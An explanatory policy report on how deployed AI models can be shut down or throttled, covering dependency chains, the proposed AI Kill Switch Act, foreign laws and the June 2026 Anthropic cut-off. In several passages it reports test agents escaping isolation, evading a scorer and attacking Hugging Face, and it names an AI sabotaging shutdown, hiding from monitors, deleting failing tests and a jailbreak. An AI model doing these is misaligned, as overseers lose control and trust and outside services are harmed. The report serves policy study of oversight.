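# Implementing shutdown and throttling mandates for deployed AI systems

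## What has to stop when a deployed AI model is ordered to stop?

A shutdown mandate is a legal duty to be able to stop an AI model that is already in use, to stop it when an authority gives the order, or both. Such duties are new, and the main U.S. proposals to create them are still bills. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to halt their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use those means after a serious incident.

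A shutdown order names a model, but it has to cover the machines, accounts and contracts used to run that model. These belong to different organisations, none of which has complete information about the others' parts. Most of the practical difficulty of shutdown mandates results from this.

### One request, from the screen to the model and back

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks a letter-writing program to draft a reply to a complaint. The insurer bought the program from a software vendor, which rents the AI model it runs on from the developer that trained it.

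When the handler clicks, the program sends the complaint to the vendor's server. The server adds text that the handler never sees, such as standing instructions about tone and length, and sends it all to an endpoint, a network address where software can send requests to a model. The server also sends a credential. Credentials are the keys, tokens, certificates and accounts that let a person or program use an endpoint or another system. This one is a long secret string that the developer issued when the vendor opened its account. Software at the endpoint checks the string and the vendor's hourly limit, charges the vendor for the request, and forwards the text to one of the many servers that hold the model's weights.

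The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, often hundreds of billions of them. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The server has loaded its copy into the memory of its chips. It puts the text through a long series of multiplications with those numbers to produce a word or part of a word, adds that to the text, and repeats the process until the letter is complete. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. The letter returns by the same route and reaches the handler a few seconds after the click.

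Between requests the model's weights sit idle in memory, and at any moment many identical copies, in several data centres, may be answering other people. Stopping the model therefore means stopping inference, which can be done in more than one place. The developer can unload the weights, close the endpoint or cancel the vendor's credential, and the vendor can switch off the feature. In each case the handler gets no letter, but the choice affects who else loses service. Cancelling the credential cuts off all of this vendor's clients and nobody else, while closing the endpoint cuts off every customer who uses it.

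Some products are AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. In the insurer's case, an agent might send the letter and pay the claim itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes the model in such a system from the software that acts on its output. The model only produces text requesting that an email be sent, and an ordinary program that holds the mail account's credentials sends it. Revoking those credentials therefore stops the agent from sending email, whatever the model produces. Stopping only the model leaves the credentials valid and the agent's scheduled jobs in the queue, and the operator can connect a different model the same afternoon.

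The best-known regulatory thresholds for AI, in the EU's AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order, are based on the computing power used in training and do not address inference, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out. A training run is one very large job for an identifiable customer, whereas inference arrives as a stream of small requests, many of them generated by programs, and identifying who is behind each one is a different problem.

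### A switch for one machine

The idea of an emergency stop comes from industrial safety. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of safety instrumented systems in refineries and chemical plants, which use sensors, control logic and valves to bring a process to a safe state when a reading crosses a set limit.

*Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the rules for stopping single machines. One human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop overrides every other function and holds until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. Each stop device covers a section of the machinery, called its "span of control", which the designers fix in advance. The designers must also make sure that nobody has to think through the effects before pressing the button.

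A model served to the public has no span of control fixed in advance, because its developer keeps adding servers, cloud partners and customers, and some of those customers have customers of their own. It is also unsafe to order the model off without thinking through the effects. When writing rules under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary would have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, whereas the machinery standard doesn't require the person pressing the stop button to weigh such effects.

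How hard it is to stop a model depends largely on the scope of the stop. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, quoted in Hall's *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, considers a local cutoff probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one almost impossible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also treats shutdown as relatively straightforward if the AI systems are contained to data centres. An open-weight model does not meet that condition, because anybody can download its weights and run them on suitable hardware.

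Even inside known data centres, the dependencies that build up around a model are usually a bigger obstacle to stopping it than the machinery. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that neither had been out long enough to accumulate significant dependencies, but a model that has been on sale for a year has them. Perez compares the problem to a railway, where stopping one train changes what the trains behind it may safely do. With AI agents, a halt at one site can also leave the activity running at another.

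### Five things an order to stop could mean

A developer can stop a deployed model through a range of measures, which differ greatly in what they leave running. Public debate tends to use a single term for all of them, such as "shutdown" or "kill switch".

| Measure | What changes | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | The model works more slowly, less often or for fewer people | The model, with all its abilities, for whoever still gets through |
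| Capability restriction | Some function is off, such as web browsing or answers on virology | Everything else the model does |
| Suspension | Access ends for a time, for everyone or for named accounts, users or uses | Service to anyone outside the suspension; the weights stay in place, ready for use |
| Shutdown | All inference ends, for every user and on every system the order covers | Products built on the model, which now return errors or switch to another model; agents' credentials for other systems; copies outside the order |
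| Deletion of weights | A holder destroys its copy | Every copy in other hands |

O'Brien and colleagues list several ways to throttle a model: capping the number of prompts users may submit in a given time, the calls the model may make to other software, the number of end users, or the number of applications built on it. In one of their hypothetical incidents, a company brings back an hourly prompt limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it cleared in advance, such as emergency services. Such a cap reduces the volume of use but doesn't prevent the model from giving a dangerous answer to a prompt within the limit.

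Capability restrictions are more selective, but their effect is easy to overestimate. A developer can block outputs that look like malware or viral genomes, remove the model's access to outside tools, or stop customers from fine-tuning it (training it further for their own purposes). A filter leaves the underlying ability in the weights, and so does training on human feedback. O'Brien and colleagues caution that such training steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability behind them.

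A partial suspension works only if the company can identify the users it must cut off. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The House bill lists stopping inference, terminating user access and shutting down as separate actions, but defines none of them. Terminating user access doesn't necessarily stop inference, because a developer can cut off every customer and still run the model for its own engineers or for automated work inside the company. Ending user access may be enough to address misuse by outsiders. But if the concern is the model's own behaviour, internal use matters too, and it may be unclear whether an order that mentions only "access" covers it.

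Deleting the weights is the strongest measure against a developer who might quietly restart the model. But deletion is irreversible if no other copy exists, and it destroys evidence that investigators may want. The House bill would instead require a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights and the telemetry (automatic records of how the system ran). A regulator who wanted the model permanently deleted would need some other power, and would still have to deal with any copies held elsewhere.

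### Who sees what

Several organisations sit between the claims handler and the model's weights. Ansari notes that the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who sends it requests are generally different parties. Companies that resell and repackage access, and software agents that act for users, bring the total to at least five. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for all of them: an actor can generally see and control only what it directly manages.

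The developer knows which accounts it has opened, which credentials it has issued and what traffic passes through its own endpoints, but not whose requests a vendor sends with its credential. The insurer's complaint letter arrives as another request from the vendor, and the developer can't tell that it is the insurer's unless the text mentions the insurer. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that, for user-level restrictions, paying customers are fairly easy to identify, while identifying the users of downstream applications is harder and may require identity checks and data-sharing between companies.

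Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers and often sell access to other companies' models. Someone who buys access to a model there typically uses credentials issued by the platform and pays the platform. The platform knows who the customer is, but whether the developer does depends on its contract with the platform. Such arrangements are common, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) documents many of them using news articles and company announcements. In its data, OpenAI serves its models through Google Cloud, IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger model, and ByteDance accesses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence.

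The vendor knows its clients and which endpoint its product calls. It usually cannot see the machines behind that endpoint, and it cannot see the other tools its clients use, several of which may run on the same model. Others cannot see what the vendor adds to a request. *Position is Power* (2025) describes chains in which each organisation sees only the instructions it contributed, and borrows the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what any one of them can see.

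The insurer has the least technical information of any party in the chain and may know the product only by its brand name. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds that people and organisations at this end of the chain often have limited visibility into what happens upstream. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes this partly to commercial confidentiality, which keeps knowledge of risks from passing down the chain. But only the insurer knows what the letters are for, how many claims will pile up without them, and whether its staff could write them by hand for a week. An official weighing a shutdown needs that information, yet the insurer is the party furthest from whoever can switch the model off.

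Agents make it even harder to tell what has to stop. An agent often works under its user's credentials, so its actions look like the user's own to services such as email providers and banks. It may also start other agents to do parts of the job. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when sub-agents start further sub-agents, the chain of accountability grows faster than any single actor can trace it.

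### The dependency map

What an order needs, then, is a dependency map: a record of the endpoints, credentials, products and users connected to a model, and of how they are connected. The natural form for it is a graph, in the mathematician's sense of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The nodes are model versions, endpoints, credentials, products and users. An arrow from one node to another means that the first "calls", "opens" or "relies on" the second. For the claims handler the chain runs as follows:

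handler —relies on→ letter program —relies on→ vendor's credential —opens→ endpoint —calls→ model version

With the arrows drawn this way, the effect of a stop is a matter of following them backwards. If *m* is the model version under the order, the set of nodes that may lose service is

D(*m*) = { *x* : a chain of arrows leads from *x* to *m* }.

The same rule works for any other node. If the vendor's credential replaces *m*, D contains the vendor's product and everyone who relies on it, but none of the developer's other customers. Not everything in D will necessarily lose service, because a product that can also call a second model has an alternative. A useful map would record such alternatives too.

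Researchers have drawn similar graphs for other purposes. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) uses models and datasets as nodes, with arrows running from supplier to product. It reports that the maker of a component typically knows its direct suppliers, sometimes knows their suppliers, and generally does not know the whole graph. The paper also shows why model versions are difficult to treat as distinct nodes. When a company fine-tunes a model on its own data, it is hard to tell from the finished product which model the company started with. An order to stop the original model has to specify whether it also covers models fine-tuned from it, and if it does, someone has to find them.

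Cen and colleagues work at a higher level, mapping relationships between organisations. Starting from 36 model providers, they used automated searches to collect more than 13,000 public documents, from which they built a network of about 9,700 organisations and other actors. When they checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, one had the wrong status, and four had sources they could no longer check. This small sample suggests that the recorded relationships are mostly accurate. Missing relationships are a bigger concern, because private deals do not appear in public documents and coverage is sparser beyond the large providers. An official could learn from this dataset that IBM rents models from OpenAI, but not which credential to revoke or which of IBM's clients would be affected.

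A developer's own records can omit most of the organisations that depend on its model. In an invented example, a developer has 200 direct customers, of which 180 use the model only for themselves. The other 20 are software vendors, and each sells a product built on the model to 500 client organisations. That adds 10,000 clients, so 10,200 organisations depend on the model. The developer's records list only the 200 direct customers, about 2% of the total.

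The calculation assumes that no client buys from more than one vendor. If every client bought from exactly two, there would be only 5,000 distinct clients, and the share the developer can name would rise to just under 4%. Another layer of resale would lower the share. If 100 of the original 10,000 clients each supplied 50 further organisations, the total would be 15,200, of which the developer could name 1.3%. The exact figure varies with these assumptions, but one step of resale is enough to hide nearly all the organisations from the developer.

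If each vendor uses one credential, the 10,000 organisations whose names are missing all depend on 20 credentials. The developer can cut off about 98% of the dependent organisations as quickly as it can revoke those credentials, but without the vendors' help it cannot warn any of their clients or spare a hospital among them. The list would be complete if all 20 vendors replied in full, but each vendor that is slow to reply, or considers its client list confidential, leaves 500 names missing. Under the House bill, a company that received an emergency order would have to notify each operator and user "to the extent practicable". This developer could notify only 200 of them from its own records.

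## Which laws and orders can require a shutdown or throttling, and what do they demand?

As of December 2026, no American law written for AI lets an official order a running model to stop. When the US government wanted foreign nationals cut off from two Anthropic models in June, it used export controls. The European Union, South Korea, China and Vietnam have some powers in force to stop AI systems, but most concern whether a product can be on the market or what content a service carries. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding power, duty or design requirement to stop anything.

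The bills before the US Congress cover stopping a model in more detail than most laws in force abroad. The most detailed bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, which followed an accident at OpenAI.

### The incident behind the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running about 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Perez, the agents found a way to communicate, set up a message board, got onto the open internet and tried to evade the automated scorer. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that they also used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without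 knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Until then, even an official with the legal power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to give the order to. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to both the OpenAI incident and the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

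### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company has duties under the bill if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to others through an endpoint or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

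The definition does not require a company to have trained the model, although the sponsors describe the bill as a law for developers. A cloud platform that earned $500 million from somebody else's model could have the same duties as the developer. The vendor of the insurer's letter-writing program would almost certainly be too small to have any duties, although it is the company that knows who its clients are.

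Also within 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule that obliges covered companies to maintain four technical capabilities:

- stopping inference
- terminating user access
- suspending an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
- shutting the system down

This list omits throttling, although the sponsors' press release includes it among the abilities that companies would have to maintain. The House bill puts throttling in a separate list of graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rule. These start with slowing inference, limiting user access or reducing the model's computing power, and progress to disabling a capability, suspending the system and shutting it down. They also include moving dependent operations to a backup or to an earlier version of the model. Because the Secretary only has to consider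 these measures, the rule could still leave out throttling and backups.

An emergency order could probably include throttling, since the Secretary may order any "proportionate" action, and Perez reads the power that way. But a company can throttle one group of customers only if it has already built the controls to do so. If the rule doesn't require those controls, the Secretary may find that the company can shut the system down but can't throttle it selectively.

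#### What counts as an incident

The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", and the House bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
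- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Ten deaths is a high threshold, but the definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets no minimum harm. Read literally, it would include a programming agent that deletes a failing test so that it can report success, although the proportionality requirement would limit what the Secretary could do about such a case.

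Under the bill's text, the Secretary can use the emergency power only after determining that an incident has occurred. This is narrower than press coverage suggested. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes an authority over models that the government "deems too dangerous". The graduated measures are meant for cases where there is evidence of a "credible risk", but they are capabilities for companies to maintain. The emergency power has no equivalent wording, so an official could not issue an order solely because they expected an imminent catastrophe.

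The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.) The exclusion makes sense because developers test for exactly this kind of behaviour, and they would test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. Strangely, though, the bill leaves unclear whether the exclusion covers the OpenAI incident that prompted it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI's statement that the incident occurred "during an internal evaluation". An official could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't put that condition on "other structured testing".

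The June withdrawal fits the definition of a covered incident even less well. The government acted after learning of a method for bypassing the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic maintained that nobody had shown any harm. The definition covers a model altering its own restrictions, not a person getting around them, so without deaths or large losses the episode probably would not have qualified. The sponsors' claim that the bill addresses both cases is therefore doubtful for the emergency power, though the duty to maintain a working shutdown would have applied to both companies if they met the thresholds.

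#### The order, the notice and the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify operators and users, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary would check this by audit or inspection. The House bill sets no deadline in hours for any of these steps.

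Each operator or user must receive notice of the order and how far it might affect them, but only "to the extent practicable". The bill does not require anyone to keep a dependency map or require vendors to pass on their clients' names. The Secretary could subpoena documents, but that takes time and produces only existing records.

A company that disputes an order has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition counts as refused if the Secretary misses that deadline. The petition does not suspend the order, so a model withdrawn by mistake could stay offline for a week before the first review ends. The company also has 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

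Penalties can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that ignored an emergency order throughout that first week would risk $140 million. That is severe for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, since 25 days of fines would equal the threshold itself. But a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and might find the fine cheaper than the shutdown. The Attorney General could also go to court, and a court order would probably be the more serious threat to a developer of that size.

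One clause could weaken the whole scheme by excusing any violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty report, but the clause also applies to the emergency provisions, so a company whose shutdown failed because of a software fault might have a month to repair it without penalty.

The bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, went to the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

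### Other American proposals and the laws they would add to

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build a kill switch for it. The company, not the government, would decide whether to use the switch. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, saying another study would delay action.

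The House bill's thresholds would partly address Paul's objection, because a small company's prescription software would fall below them. But if that software ran on a covered model, an order against the model could still take the software out of service.

Two broader proposals, neither of which is law, would act mainly before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would let the government block dangerous models.

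California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which Perez describes as covering the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. SB 1047 demanded more preparation in these respects than the House bill does, but it did not give a public authority the power to order a shutdown.

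Newsom has since moved towards such a power. In September 2026 he appointed four experts to advise on the state's AI safety laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The resulting recommendations would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to Khari Johnson of CalMatters in the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

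These are recommendations, and legislators can't introduce bills to enact them until they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

Existing state laws mostly require developers to provide information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Perez points out that neither law authorizes the office that receives the report to interrupt the model. California's normal reporting deadline is 15 days, the same as in the House bill. The state's experts want to cut it to 48 hours, which would make the reports far more useful for emergency decisions.

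Under California's AI Transparency Act, which has applied since August 2026, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has modified the AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. That customer must then stop using the system, but other customers can continue.

A federal executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary government access to new models before release and expressly creates no licensing requirement. Perez finds that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all commit them to delaying or withholding development or deployment under certain conditions, but that none provides for a model that is already running.

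### Powers in force outside the United States

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to design them so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The organisation using the system (the deployer) must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A provider that finds its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Most of these high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them by up to 16 months.

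The second is the market, where national authorities can require an operator to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules within at most 15 working days. For general-purpose models, which thousands of products are built on, the power belongs to the Commission. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily fine in the House bill.

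The Act requires a stop button, but, as Perez observes, no public authority can press it, and the deployer who can press it controls only its own use. Responsibility can also move away from the people able to act. If a vendor puts its own name on a high-risk system, the vendor becomes the legal provider, even when another company still runs the underlying model. That company must then cooperate with the vendor, but mainly to help it show that the system meets the rules.

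South Korea has the most direct shutdown power on paper. Under a law on digital services, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this power would work in a real emergency, because the law spreads it across the central government with no lead agency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the Minister of Science and ICT order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation.

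Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. The responsible state agencies can also require a suspension or recall.

Chinese rules grew out of the control of information. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing and transmitting it. Regulators can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. Measures on human-like chatbots, in effect since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop it, and to keep the relevant records. This is one of the few binding rules anywhere that provide for a step short of a full shutdown, though it does not mention throttling.

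Britain has no comparable law, and in September 2026 its government rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale (2026) reports the decision in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The objection in the headline is that models built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. This is a fair objection when the danger originates abroad, but it is weaker against a narrower power to stop a model from running in British data centres or serving British hospitals and banks, where a national order could have some effect.

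The table compares the main provisions by who can decide on a stop and what the decision applies to.

| Provision | Status in December 2026 | Who decides | What the stop applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | European Commission | The model's availability on the market |
| EU AI Act, market surveillance | In force | National authorities | A system's availability, or its use through a recall |
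| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Enacted; the Commission proposed a later start | Human overseer or deployer | The running system, for that deployer only |
| Korea, Intelligent Informatization Act | In force | Head of any central agency | The running system |
| Korea, AI Framework Act | In force | Minister of Science and ICT | The violation, which may mean the service |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | In force | State agencies, developers and providers | The running system or its availability |
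| China, 2023 and 2026 measures | In force | Regulators and providers | The service or some of its functions |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, in subcommittee | Secretary of Homeland Security | The running system |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senate bill, fast-track request blocked | The company | The model |
| California's recommendations | No bill yet | State officials, if the company refuses | The model |

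The last column matters in an emergency because taking a model off the market prevents new sales and may eventually end its use, whereas stopping a running system ends its activity directly. Among the binding provisions in Perez's survey, only those of the EU, Korea's older law and Vietnam concern a system in operation, and in the EU private parties are responsible for that part. No instrument in force covers the servers a deployment runs on, their chips or their power supply.

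### Who should decide, and on what evidence?

Supporters of the House bill want the federal government to be able to act quickly under a law written for the purpose. Lieu's press release calls the use of export law in June awkward. In the same release, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the bill, argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a model that has gone out of control. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though that result doesn't show whether voters would want the Secretary of Homeland Security to have the power to order a shutdown.

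Perez provides better evidence that authority is missing. He had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In 972 of these, nobody stopped the system. A stop was possible in principle in 632 of the 972, but 506 of those cases lacked the necessary legal or institutional authority and the other 126 lacked the necessary technology.

These totals make the case for new legal powers look stronger than it is. Perez's coding rules classify deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms as legal gaps, which raises the legal share considerably. The pattern reverses for agentic systems, where 30 of the 35 cases in which a stop was possible but absent lacked the technology and only five lacked the authority. The sample is small, and half of those 30 cases were vehicles. Still, for the kind of system that prompted the House bill,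 the data support the duty to build a working stop more strongly than the power to order one.

The main legal objection is that a power the government can use quickly, with no standard for when to use it, is open to abuse. Alan Rozenshtein made this argument about the June directive in Lawfare. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes his view as being that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) extend the objection to the new proposals, which they say leave it dangerously unclear who would invoke the power, what that would trigger, and when it would be justified.

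In 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law, and TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found this was likely unlawful retaliation for protected speech. The finding is not a final judgment, and the dispute was about government purchasing. But an official willing to punish a company through procurement could also try to do it through a shutdown order, which would do far more damage to the company and to everyone who relies on its models.

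Defenders of a statute can accept much of this, since the government has already improvised without one. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it contested the directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process "grounded in technical facts". The House bill would define an incident, require a report to Congress and provide for court review. Perez would also require every order to state its reasons and to expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary. The House bill has no such expiry rule. The expiry rule seems the most valuable of the proposed changes, because it would let the government act within hours while making it harder to keep a mistaken or vindictive order in place.

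Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen reject the idea of a kill switch in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They describe a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers, and they regard such scenarios as science fiction that makes for bad policy. Nothing so destructive has happened, but nine days before the article appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, which makes a flat dismissal harder to defend. The password example also illustrates why a shutdown mechanism has to work independently of anything the model can change.

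Kennedy's alternative is to leave the decision to the company, which usually understands the model best and can act without waiting for an agency. But the company also has the most to lose from a shutdown. Perez regards this as the central difficulty of evidence, because the company that designs the tests and interprets the results has legal, financial and reputational interests in keeping the model running. An outside regulator has less of a conflict of interest but depends heavily on what the company chooses to disclose.

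The EU's reliance on deployers does not solve the problem. A deployer must judge whether a system presents a risk even when used according to its instructions, which the provider writes. Banks and hospitals may well notice harm before the developer does, but the EU requires them only to suspend their own use and notify the provider and the authorities. They have no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere. A regulator that wanted early warning would benefit from collecting their reports directly.

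California's proposal falls between the two, because the company would act first and the state would step in if it refused. This uses the developer's speed and knowledge and gives the state a clear event to respond to. It works less well when the company doesn't know that anything is wrong, as OpenAI didn't in July, or disagrees in good faith about the danger. In the second case, officials would need their own technical evidence, which is a good argument for the independent testing that the same recommendations would require.

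A company that must obey an urgent order also needs to be sure the order is genuine, since a forged one would be an easy way to take a competitor's or a hospital's software offline. Perez argues that any stop command needs authentication and a check that the sender has authority over that particular measure. The House bill does not specify how a company should do either.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, think the whole debate focuses too much on who should decide and too little on how to carry out the decision. There has also been little discussion of how a stop should end. None of the laws in force that Perez surveyed specifies who may allow a model to return to service or what evidence that person would need, and neither does the House bill.

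## What happened when the United States ordered access to two models cut off in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and withdrew both from every customer that Friday night. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had extra safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of organisations could use it, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. The US government had demanded that no foreign national use either model without a licence, which was narrower than a shutdown.

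### From release to cut-off

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models through Amazon Web Services (AWS). That week, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that got around its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

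The 90-minute deadline often cited in press reports comes from unnamed people close to Anthropic, and it was set in a phone call before the written directive. According to Axios's source, the government called at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, and told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", but gave no details. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) also attributes the deadline to a person close to the company. The models were still up when the deadline would have expired at 2:30 pm. The written directive arrived almost three hours later, at 5:21 pm according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately.

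Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic received. A person familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without prior communication. An administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress later asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when and through what channel the first contact took place.

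Timestamps for the rest of the evening are available in outage notices that two services, IsDown and Pingoru, copied from other companies. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice, Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces the one from AWS, and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) reproduces one from Netlify, a web-hosting company whose customers could call Fable 5 through its product.

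| Eastern time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 1:00 pm | Officials demand by phone that both models come down within 90 minutes | Axios, from an Anthropic source |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive | Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models | IsDown |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | Pingoru |
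| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |
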